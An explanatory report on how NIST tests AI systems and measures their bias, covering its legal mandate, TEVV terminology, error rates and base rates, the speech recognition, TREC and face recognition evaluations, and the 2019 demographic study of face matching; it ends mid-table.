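# The National Institute of Standards and Technology's Role in Testing AI and Measuring Its Bias

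## What NIST is and how it describes the testing of AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement institute of the United States. It was founded in 1901, is part of the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers, according to *U.S. Standards System*, StandardsPortal's guide to how American standards are developed. Much of its work concerns physical measurement. NIST offers nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 standard reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that laboratories use to check their instruments, according to *NIST Strategy Overview* (Szakal, 2026).

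NIST also publishes voluntary guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), tests AI systems and develops methods that others can use for their own tests. Part of this work concerns whether AI systems are biased, meaning that they make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and how to detect such bias.

Federal law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. A face matcher, a program that sorts job applications and a chatbot all qualify. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory documents. He had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The order borrows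 the existing legal definition of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, so both terms cover the same systems. This report uses "AI" except in titles. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments. NIST now traces its "SI" work to the fingerprint identification systems of the late 1960s on its page *SI measurement and evaluation*, but its programmes keep "AI" in their names.

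### Guidance, standards and who has to follow them

NIST cannot fine a company, license a product or order a system off the market. Its guidance is binding only when a legislature adopts it in a statute, a regulator in a rule, or a buyer in a contract. Ignoring NIST's advice on bias is not in itself illegal, but a software company that did so would be in breach of any contract it had signed that made the advice a condition of sale. NIST also advises other federal agencies on the use of voluntary standards but, as StandardsPortal notes, has no control over their standards work.

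Private organisations produce most technical standards in the United States. Committees of companies, researchers, public bodies and other interested parties negotiate a text until they reach consensus, and each firm then decides whether to use it. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made NIST responsible for coordinating the government's work on standards and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard) with the private sector's. Agencies report on their work under the 1995 law and under Circular A-119, a White House budget office instruction on voluntary consensus standards. The Department of Commerce filed such a report for fiscal 2025.

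NIST controls only a small part of the standards process in its AI Standards Zero Drafts project, which began in March 2025. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the agency collects comments on a topic, writes as complete a preliminary draft as it can, and gives it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. If the American committee proposes the draft and the international subcommittee takes it up, the members negotiate the text as usual. NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any typical contributor. It does have the advantage of supplying the first text and much of the measurement research behind it, and committees often find it easier to amend a draft than to start one.

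### The mandate for AI

NIST's main legal authority for this work is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Its provisions on NIST now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Congress gave the agency four duties:

- to advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods for AI;
- to support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems;
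- to support technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI;
- to support technical standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

These are obligations because the text uses "shall". It uses "may" for a longer list of optional activities: researching auditing methods and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), working on documentation that includes measures of fairness, and producing data sets for research. In 2022, Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack.

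Congress also gave NIST two years to develop a risk management framework with other organisations, and required that it be voluntary. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. As part of the framework, NIST had to establish common definitions of the aspects of trustworthiness, including "fairness" and "bias". Congress thus ordered work on tests for bias and largely left NIST to decide what the word covers.

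The same provisions authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, and gave no figure for later years. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must still appropriate the money. NIST's duties under these provisions continue after the authorisation expires.

Presidents also give NIST instructions, which change faster than those from Congress. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists an October 2023 order that directed the agency to write guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he recommended many tasks for NIST, including building up the practice of AI evaluation and examining national security risks in the most advanced models. A president can redirect much of the agency's effort this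 way, but removing its duty to support standards for bias testing would take an act of Congress.

Two units do most of NIST's AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory is one of NIST's five research laboratories, according to the agency's main AI page (dated 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*). It is responsible for the AI RMF, the long-running tests of face recognition and much of the research on measurement itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), previously the AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable AI models. It has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026, but this report uses the older abbreviation. CAISI concentrates on language models and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on CAISI's draft advice for testing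 such systems. CAISI has also worked with its British counterpart to assess the hacking abilities of one model, Kimi K3.

The laboratory is a permanent part of NIST, but CAISI's position has been less secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had unanimously backed a bill that would establish the centre in law for the first time. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called insufficient.

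### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST calls the activities that produce evidence about an AI system "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. In its 2025 outline, NIST distinguishes the four terms, partly by borrowing definitions from ISO, though people often use them interchangeably.

Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining by a defined and documented method whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The method may be quantitative or qualitative. Testing is one strict method of evaluation, in which the tester measures one or more characteristics by a specified procedure that someone else could repeat. Verification and validation are also types of evaluation. Verification establishes whether a system meets the specifications its developers were building to, and validation establishes whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

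Suppose an employer orders a program that reads job applications and marks each one "interview" or "reject". The contract requires the program to decide within two seconds, give the same answer whenever it receives the same application, and agree with the company's recruiters on at least 90 per cent of 2,000 past applications. An engineer tests the program by running the 2,000 applications through it and counting how often it agrees with the recruiters. It agrees 93 per cent of the time and meets the other two conditions, so verification succeeds.

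The employer, however, wanted the program to find people who would do the job well. Suppose the recruiters had for years rejected applicants with career gaps, though such gaps have no bearing on the work. A program that copies the recruiters faithfully will reject capable applicants for the same reason. Validation should show that the program fails its purpose even though it meets its specification. Running more of the old applications would not help, because the mistake was to use past decisions as the standard. The employer would have to compare the program's choices with evidence of how people perform on the job. It might also interview recruiters about how they use the results, which would be evaluation but not a test in NIST's sense.

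The two goals also require different knowledge. A vendor that has the specification can verify the program alone. Validation requires knowledge of the job, the applicants and the organisation, because a program that suits one job may be useless for another. NIST points out that this knowledge is usually split between the developer, who understands how the model was built but seldom knows how customers will use it, and the customer, who knows the use but lacks the technical knowledge.

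NIST acknowledges that TEVV has limits. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, so most results are estimates of likelihood based on a sample. These results also go out of date. For example, a hiring program that worked last year may do worse when different people start to apply, even if the software hasn't changed.

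The definitions are provisional. NIST took comments on the 2025 outline until September of that year. In August 2026 it published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for putting together an assessment. The first item on NIST's list of requests for comment was the definitions of the four terms, and the comment period closed on 6 October 2026. NIST was still working on this vocabulary more than three years after it published the AI RMF, which calls for TEVV. A vendor's claim that a product is "validated" therefore establishes little unless the reader also knows who validated it, for which use and against which evidence.

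### Errors, base rates and constructs

The hiring program can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive occurs when it recommends an interview for someone who could not do the job, and a false negative occurs when it rejects someone who could. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person.

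The invented counts below show how the program treats 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Able, interview | Able, reject (false negatives) | Not able, interview (false positives) | Not able, reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here it is the share who can do the job, which is 50 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

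The false negative rate is the share of able applicants whom the program rejects. It is 20 per cent in group A (10 out of 50) and 40 per cent in group B (16 out of 40), so an able applicant from group B is twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. The false positive rate is the share of unable applicants whom the program accepts. Group B has more false positives, 12 against 10, but the rate is 20 per cent in both groups. The program's overall accuracy, 76 per cent, does not show how either error rate compares between the groups.

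Base rates affect the outcome too. The program recommends interviews for 50 people in group A and 36 in group B. If its false negative rate for group B fell to 20 per cent, it would recommend 44. Group B's higher false negative rate therefore accounts for 8 points of the 14-point gap. The other 6 remain even when the groups' error rates are equal, because their base rates differ. Competing measures of fairness disagree on whether a fair program should close that remaining gap.

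Filling in the table requires knowing who is "able". Ability to do a job is a construct, the quality a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the test score. The employer cannot measure it directly and might use supervisors' ratings after a year instead. Those ratings exist only for people it hired, so a real employer could not fill in the "reject" columns from its own records. The same substitution of a number for a quality occurs throughout AI testing. NIST's *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, a catalogue of measures, links each one to a characteristic of trustworthy AI. For example, it links "secure and resilient" to the percentage of sampled views of an object that a system assigns to a false class chosen by an attacker. That percentage is exact, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by security.

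Three different complaints about the hiring program can all go under the name of bias.

A biased measurement departs systematically from the construct. Suppose the ratings understate the work of people in group B, so that 10 of the 48 whom the table lists as rightly rejected were in fact able. Group B then has 50 able members, of whom the program rejected 26, so its false negative rate is 52 per cent instead of 40, and its base rate equals group A's. The error was in the ratings, not in a change to the program, and counting more carefully against the same ratings would not have revealed it.

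A difference in error rates, such as between the 20 and 40 per cent in the table, is a statistical finding about a system. The difference can be real and important, but it does not by itself show why it arose or whether anyone has broken the law.

NIST can develop ways to measure a program's error rates, but it has no authority to decide whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully. The courts and the agencies that enforce civil rights law decide that. American law prohibits treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. In some fields, including employment, it has also recognised disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Judging such a claim requires facts beyond error rates, such as what the job requires and whether another method of selection would have worked as well. An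 employer that used an accurate program to screen only the women who applied could also be breaking the law, even if the program made mistakes about women and men equally often.

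## 1987 to 2018: shared tests for speech, text and face recognition

NIST was publishing error rates for AI systems decades before it wrote about AI risk. It used shared tests, in which many developers run their systems on the same task, with the same data and scoring method, and NIST publishes the comparison. The agency had already done something similar for computer hardware. In the 1960s and 1970s, magnetic tapes from different manufacturers varied so much in signal strength that it was hard to exchange data between them, so the agency produced reference tapes that manufacturers could check their own against (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001, *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*). In the shared tests, developers check their software against a common set of recordings, documents or photographs.

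Speech recognition had no such reference. In the 1970s, American projects tested systems on the same task but with different recordings, according to Geoffrois (2005). A common NATO database followed in the early 1980s, but developers had little incentive to use it. Government funding later provided that incentive. After an AI boom had ended in a long slump, Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, persuaded the government to fund speech research again by promising regular evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time.

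### One round of testing, step by step

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, organised the first DARPA round in March 1987 for two developers, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the procedure.

The organisers first defined a task. A system had to transcribe spoken sentences about managing naval resources, which drew on a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote 2,200 such sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them into a headset microphone.

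About half of the recordings were for building the systems and the rest were for testing them. The bureau had intended to use 1,200 test recordings for each type of system, but processing took so long that everyone settled for 100. For systems that had to handle unfamiliar voices, the bureau picked ten sentences from each of ten speakers. The developers received these recordings in the last week of February.

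They also needed rules about what counted as a correct answer, because the systems stored words differently. Carnegie Mellon's system sometimes produced "CITRUS-1", its label for one pronunciation of "citrus", which a simple comparison would have marked wrong. Under the rules, "San Diego" was one word, "Bering Strait" was two, and the year 1987 was three ("nineteen eighty seven").

Each developer then ran the recordings through its own system, scored the output and reported the results to the others. BBN reported its results at the March meeting, and Carnegie Mellon did about a month later. Three people also visited each laboratory to read 30 sentences live. The systems processed only three to five of those sentences in half an hour.

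The bureau revised the procedure after each round. By October 1987 it had written standard scoring software, and in June 1988 it enlarged the test to 300 sentences and held back other recordings for future rounds. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Tests*, Pallett (1988) acknowledged mistakes. The bureau had taken consecutive sentences from each recording session, although people tend to read carefully at the start and more casually later. In October it had deliberately reused some sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, which made the test harder than a random selection.

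Reusing the test recordings caused another problem. The rules barred developers from tuning their systems on the recordings but let them rerun the recordings to compare designs. Pallett conceded that so much repetition amounted to training on the test. A test set therefore becomes less reliable with reuse, and somebody has to keep supplying new material.

### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate. The tester aligns the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). With N words in the correct transcript, the formula is:

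Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the hearing will start at nine on Monday".

| Correct transcript | the | hearing | will | – | start | at | nine | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's output | the | hearing | will | not | start | at | five | – | Monday |
| Error | | | | insertion | | | substitution | deletion | |

The system made three errors in an eight-word sentence, so its word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 per cent.

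Each error counts the same, whatever its effect. A reader would hardly notice the missing "on", but the added "not" could make someone miss the hearing.

Scoring can also misstate error rates. The software selects the alignment with the lowest total penalty, and when the output is mostly wrong, it finds matches by chance. In a simulation of a very poor system reported by Pallett, the true deletion rate was 26.9 per cent, but the scoring method put it at 0.16 per cent. The distortion was negligible for the best systems of the time.

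Test conditions can affect error rates more than the choice of system does. BBN tested one speech recogniser with three grammars, or sets of rules about which words may follow others. Rohlicek, Roucos and colleagues (1988) reported a word error rate of 1.4 per cent when the grammar allowed roughly nine words at each point, 7.5 per cent when it allowed about 62, and 32.4 per cent when any of 1,000 words could come next. A developer could truthfully have advertised any of the three figures. For the June 1988 round, the organisers required everyone to report results both with the same middle-sized grammar and with no grammar.

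By the mid-1990s, the tests had moved from read sentences to radio and television news, which included music, background noise and unscripted talk. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, a review by Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus of NIST, gives the lowest word error rate in a 1995 pilot as 27 per cent. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), gives the lowest rates as 16.2 per cent in 1997 and 13.5 per cent in 1998. The pilot used a single business programme and the later rounds used a wider range of broadcasts, so the fall since 1995 is only a rough measure of progress. IBM's system had the lowest error rate in 1998, but NIST's significance test found no reliable difference between it and the systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

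### The Text Retrieval Conference

Search engines are harder to test than speech recognition in one respect, because a person can transcribe an hour of speech but cannot read hundreds of thousands of documents to find every one relevant to a query. Researchers had built small test collections since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, which Donna Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* treats as the origin of the approach. In 1992 Harman, of NIST, and Charles Wayne started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) to try the approach on a much larger scale, with two gigabytes of text and 50 topics, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*. Groups could take part with or without DARPA funding, and 25 did so in the first year.

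The lecture slides *Test Collections* describe how the main task came to work. NIST's assessors write 50 topics and send them to the participants, who search the collection and return up to 1,000 documents per topic, ranked by likely relevance. NIST takes the top 100 from each list, removes duplicates and has the assessors judge what is left. This "pooling" keeps the judging manageable, but it assumes that many different systems will together find most of the relevant documents. Scoring treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a later system may get no credit for being the first to find a relevant document.

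TREC's usual score is mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first position, where one document out of one is relevant, and 0.5 at the fourth, where two out of four are. The average precision for that topic is therefore 0.75, and the system's score is the mean of these averages over all topics.

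In 1998 NIST tested search and speech recognition together by asking participants to search about 100 hours of recorded news. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus report that a University of Massachusetts group scored 0.567 when it searched perfect transcripts and 0.508 when it searched a speech recogniser's output. Search results worsened only slowly as word error rates rose, and mistakes in names mattered more than mistakes in general. Testing recognisers on search gave the most useful evidence, because an archive choosing one by its word error rate might have paid for accuracy that its users would never notice.

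### The Face Recognition Vendor Test

In the speech and search tests, developers ran their own systems and returned the outputs. This was cheap, and it let researchers enter experimental systems that worked only on their own computers. But the developers had the test data, so NIST had to trust them not to study it or adjust their systems before submitting results. Honest mistakes also caused difficulties. The day after NIST published results from a telephone speech test, BBN's entry turned out to contain a bug. NIST (2000) relabelled the entry "bbn1-bug" and later added corrected runs from both BBN and AT&T. NIST recorded the changes openly, but a run that a developer repairs after seeing the results is weaker evidence than the developer's first attempt.

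Face recognition tests went further in withholding data from developers. They began with a government programme called FERET. According to *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011), many developers had been reporting almost perfect results on their own small sets of photographs. Between 1993 and 1996, FERET collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. It released some of the images for development and withheld the rest for three rounds of tests.

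The Face Recognition Vendor Test followed in 2000, once companies had products to sell. It exposed weaknesses that small private tests had missed. When the stored photographs were taken indoors and the new ones outdoors, the best of five commercial systems identified only 55 per cent of people. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technology. The 2002 round used visa photographs of 37,437 people. The testers also repeated one experiment with 12 separate groups of 3,000 people to learn how much a system's score depended on who was in the database.

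By 2018 NIST was running all the software on its own computers. Developers wrote their programs to fit an interface that NIST had specified and sent them in compiled form, which NIST could run but not read. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a test of 127 algorithms whose main data set consisted of 26.6 million photographs that no developer had seen. This arrangement protects the developers' trade secrets and the test data, but NIST can show only that one algorithm performs better than another, not why.

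Phillips and colleagues list four principles behind these tests. The testers must be independent of the developers, the data must stay hidden until the test, the method must be public, and the test must not be so easy or so hard that everyone scores alike. They call the last requirement the "three bears problem".

Patrick Grother, who ran the tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express a face recognition algorithm's accuracy. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In 2018 Grother and colleagues repeated their 2013 test exactly, searching police photographs of 1.6 million people. The table gives the false negative rate of the best algorithm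 in each year.

| What counted as a miss | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct person not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Correct person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Correct person not returned, at a threshold that gives false matches in 1 of 1,000 searches for people not in the database | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The improvement was recent and sudden, as the best failure rate had fallen only from 5 per cent in the 2010 evaluation to 4 per cent in the one published in 2014, according to NIST (2018). Developers had since replaced their older methods with convolutional neural networks, which use large numbers of images to learn what visual features to compare. Because the test was repeated exactly, this result is firmer evidence of progress than an equally striking earlier one. Live Science's *Feds* reported that the best systems' rate of false rejections fell from 20 per cent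 to 1 per cent between 2002 and 2006, but the 2002 test used visa photographs and the 2006 figure came from photographs taken in studio-like conditions.

The last row of the table matters most to an office that checks thousands of licence applicants a day for duplicate identities. Its staff cannot look at 20 candidates for each applicant, so it needs a strict threshold. When Grother and colleagues enlarged the database to 12 million people, the algorithm that most often ranked the right person first failed to do so in 0.45 per cent of searches. A detective with one photograph and time to examine 50 faces could call that technology nearly perfect. At the strict threshold the licensing office needs, even the best algorithm missed the right person in 10.7 per cent of searches.

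### What the scores leave out

A shared test is good evidence of which system is more accurate at a defined task, and by how much. This is valuable to buyers, who would have had difficulty learning it from sales literature. In 2018, systems' error rates in the same scenario ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to over 50 per cent.

The buyer learns much less about what will happen when people use the product. Grother and colleagues did not test border gates with live travellers or measure the accuracy of the people who review possible matches, although they noted that human review is prone to error. In a police investigation, a reviewer always makes the final comparison. An algorithm's score does not reflect that reviewer's accuracy or what other evidence the police require, though both affect whether an innocent person is arrested.

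An average also depends on whom the testers include. The 1987 test of systems for unfamiliar voices used ten speakers. Seven were men, and all nine whose race Pallett recorded were white. A low error rate for that group would have given little evidence of how well the systems recognized other people's speech. In its 2018 face recognition report, NIST left demographic differences to a separate study, which it published in 2019.

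Critics of shared tests object that they steer research towards the score. Grother and colleagues give an example from outside NIST, where academic work on face recognition had concentrated on a public benchmark called Labeled Faces in the Wild. It tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person, and it tolerates many false matches. Grother and colleagues considered this an easy task, very different from searching millions of faces with very few false positives. Researchers had made progress on varied poses and lighting, which raised their scores, but a high score did not show that a system was ready for a national database.

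Defenders reply that steering is part of the purpose. In 2004 the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a separate government project, set developers a target of improving tenfold on the 2002 results, and NIST used its 2006 test to check whether they had met it. Hidden data makes it difficult to raise a score by memorising answers, and organisers can change the task once it becomes easy, as they did when speech tests moved from read sentences to news broadcasts. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus called the tests and data "of inestimable value" to developing speech and language technology. They ran the tests themselves, but the results of the 2018 repeat also support the view that developers competing on a well-chosen task can improve quickly.

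That defence is strongest for qualities that the organisers score. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the people in a test, halving its error rate will barely change the average, so a developer who wants a higher rank will usually gain more by working on something else.

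## 2019 to 2022: error rates of face recognition by sex, age and origin

NIST had given developers error rates by sex, age and race since 2017, but its rankings still rewarded them mainly for reducing false negatives overall. In December 2019 it published a much larger study of group differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), as Interagency Report 8280. The study tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. NIST did not retrain or adjust the submitted algorithms.

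At the time, much of the public argument about biased face recognition rested on two MIT studies of programs that guess a person's sex from one photograph. Two of those programs were wrong about black women almost 35 per cent of the time. Neither study tested programs that match faces, so the results gave no error rate for face recognition, though they were a good reason to measure one.

### The photographs and the groups

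The photographs came from four government sources:

- police mugshots taken in the United States;
- photographs of people applying for immigration benefits;
- visa photographs;
- photographs of travellers entering the United States.

The first three sets mostly meet official portrait standards, but the border photographs often do not, because officers take them quickly and in poor lighting.

All four sets included each person's sex and age, but only the mugshots included race, recorded as white, black, Asian or American Indian. For the other sets, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race. To make this more reasonable, it analysed only 24 countries where there had been relatively little long-distance immigration, and grouped them into seven regions. The labels are still rough, because "South Asia" includes Iran and Iraq, for example, and country of birth does not distinguish between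 a country's ethnic groups.

Grother and colleagues did not try to measure skin tone, partly because software that estimates it might work better for some groups than for others. They also did not try to explain the differences they found, so the study can show that an algorithm makes more mistakes about people born in Vietnam than about people born in Poland, but not whether the cause is the faces, the photographs or the algorithm's training.

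### How one threshold produces different error rates

One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares its user's face with the owner's. The algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. NIST calls the false positive rate in verification the false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold.

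Most systems use one threshold for everyone, but an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another. Even a modest shift in these scores can greatly change the false match rate, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of their distribution.

Suppose strangers' scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the threshold gives group A a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If group B's scores average half a standard deviation higher, its rate is about 6 in 10,000, and if they average a full standard deviation higher, it is about 33 in 10,000. Most pairs in both groups still score well below the threshold.

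Some academic studies missed the differences in false positives between groups because they set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group had the same false match rate, and then compared only false negatives. A real system with a single threshold would produce those differences.

False match rates also depend on which people are compared. Testers had often paired strangers at random, so that many pairs were as different as an old man and a young woman. An impostor would more likely use a stolen passport from somebody of the same sex, age and origin. Grother and colleagues used an algorithm from Imperial College London as their main example. Its false match rate within each country rose more than tenfold when they compared only people who shared all three characteristics. A test with random pairs would have made the system look much more secure than it was.

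### False positives

For the main international test, NIST set the threshold of each of 126 verification algorithms to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 on mugshots. It then used each algorithm to make 195 billion comparisons between immigration application photographs of different people.

False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were usually highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. When the Imperial algorithm compared people of the same sex and country, its rate was 0.0046 per cent for Poland and 0.24 per cent for Vietnam, about 50 times as high. Grother and colleagues likened a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

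Almost all the algorithms had their highest false match rate on Somali faces. The researchers rejected the possibility that this was an artefact of people being listed twice under different names, which would make correct matches count as false ones. The rate was also high between Somali and Ethiopian faces, and duplicate records would be unlikely to cross a national boundary. The result for men came from 1.7 million comparisons involving 1,974 people, so the sample was not tiny either.

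Most algorithms had false match rates two to five times as high for women as for men. Rates were also higher for the oldest adults and youngest children than for middle-aged people. Among the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. The Imperial algorithm, at a threshold that gave 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons of white men, gave 47 in 10,000 for American Indian men and 68 in 10,000 for American Indian women.

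These gaps are not inevitable. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. One from Yitu, among the most accurate in the test, also had much smaller differences for West Africans. Yitu had said that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Training data is therefore a plausible cause, but other Chinese algorithms had the usual high rates on East Asian faces, and the few algorithms from South Asian developers did no better on South Asian faces.

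### False negatives

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. They differed much more between algorithms, from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. A buyer could therefore avoid most false negatives for every group by choosing an accurate algorithm.

Differences of a factor of three were typical, but some were larger. At one threshold, the Imperial algorithm failed to match 0.21 per cent of mugshot pairs of black men and 1.70 per cent of pairs of American Indian women, an eightfold difference.

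The groups with the most false negatives also varied with the type of photograph. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people the highest. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. The researchers found that dark-skinned travellers were underexposed against bright backgrounds in the border photographs, which did not happen in the mugshots. Lighting is therefore a likely cause, but the two tests also covered different populations. The time between a person's two mugshots may also have affected the results, because ageing makes people harder to match.

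Women often had higher false negative rates than men, but in the border test the reverse was true for people born in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica.

In its announcement of the study, NIST defined a differential as a variation in an algorithm's ability to match two images of the same person. That definition covers only false negatives, although the study's main finding concerned false positives. The two errors harm different people. When a phone rejects its owner, the owner can try again, whereas a false match lets a stranger in. In a search for visa fraud, a false negative helps the person committing fraud, while a false positive can lead to an accusation against an innocent person.

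### From one comparison to a database search

One-to-many search compares one photograph with every face in a database. Its false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one face scoring at or above the threshold. Each search makes many comparisons, so even a small error rate per comparison adds up.

If *p* is the false match rate for one comparison, *N* is the number of faces in the database and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

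1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At a false match rate of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one false match in a search of 10,000 faces is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 per cent. For a group with ten times that rate, it is about 9.5 per cent. The table extends the example to larger databases.

| False match rate per comparison | 10,000 faces | 100,000 faces | 1,000,000 faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
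| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

As the database grows, the ratio between the groups shrinks from nearly ten to less than two, but only because both groups get false matches in most searches. An operator would avoid this by using a stricter threshold. To keep false positives to 1 search in 100 with a database of a million faces, the false match rate must be about 1 in 100 million. Access control systems typically aim for a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

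The example assumes that every comparison has the same false match rate. In practice, most false matches occur between people of similar origin, sex and age, so the chance of one depends on who is in the database. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 10,000 people belong to the group with the higher rate, and that false matches with the other 9,000 are rare enough to ignore. A search for someone from that group then has about a 1 per cent chance of a false match instead of 9.5 per cent. The disadvantage is greatest where the group is well represented both in the database and among the people searched for.

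Real searches also depart from the formula because their comparisons are not independent. Every comparison in a search uses the same photograph, and some faces resemble many others. False matches therefore cluster in fewer searches, so the share of searches with at least one is lower than the formula predicts. However, a person whose relative is in the database can face a higher risk of a false match than the formula predicts. In NIST's tests, identical twins produced false matches at every practical threshold.

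Some search algorithms do not simply make *N* separate comparisons and sort the scores, and for some of these the false positive rate hardly depends on the size of the database. Grother and colleagues could detect no false positive differential in search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC. One of the NEC algorithms was, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. Many other algorithms produced about ten times as many false positives for black women as for the comparison group. Buyers cannot tell from one-to-one results which kind of search algorithm a vendor is selling, so NIST has to test searches separately.

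### Adjusting the threshold

An operator who finds a high false match rate in one group can raise the threshold, but this produces more false negatives in every group. In NIST's example, the operator wants no more than 1 false match in 5,000 comparisons. The threshold meets this target for group X, but an audit finds a rate of 1 in 1,000 for group Y. Raising the threshold until group Y meets the target makes group X's false match rate lower than necessary. The operator might reasonably leave the threshold alone if members of group Y rarely use the system.

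Some researchers have proposed setting a separate threshold for each group, which would avoid that trade-off. A border system could use the age, sex and nationality in a traveller's passport to select the threshold. Grother and colleagues advised against this because impostors could exploit it. Stolen passports from a country with a lenient threshold would become more valuable. The operator would also have to establish the right threshold for each group.

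The better solution is an algorithm whose false match rates are similar across groups to begin with. The researchers recommended work on more diverse training data and on combining face recognition with iris recognition, which can tell identical twins apart. They also noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups is tolerable in any use of biometrics.

### Reducing many error rates to one figure

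The 2019 study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, too many for most buyers to compare. In July 2022 NIST published Interagency Report 8429, on how to summarise differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, describes several draft summary measures. "FRTE" stands for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the present name of the recognition tests that NIST ran as part of FRVT until May 2024.

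To measure false positives, NIST calculates each algorithm's false match rate in 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It then summarizes the 50 rates in several ways. The table applies four of these summaries to three invented algorithms, with only five groups each to keep the arithmetic short. The geometric mean of five rates is the fifth root of their product. The last column gives the average distance of the rates from that mean, measured in powers of ten.

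| Algorithm | False matches per million, by group | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ ordinary mean | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Average distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
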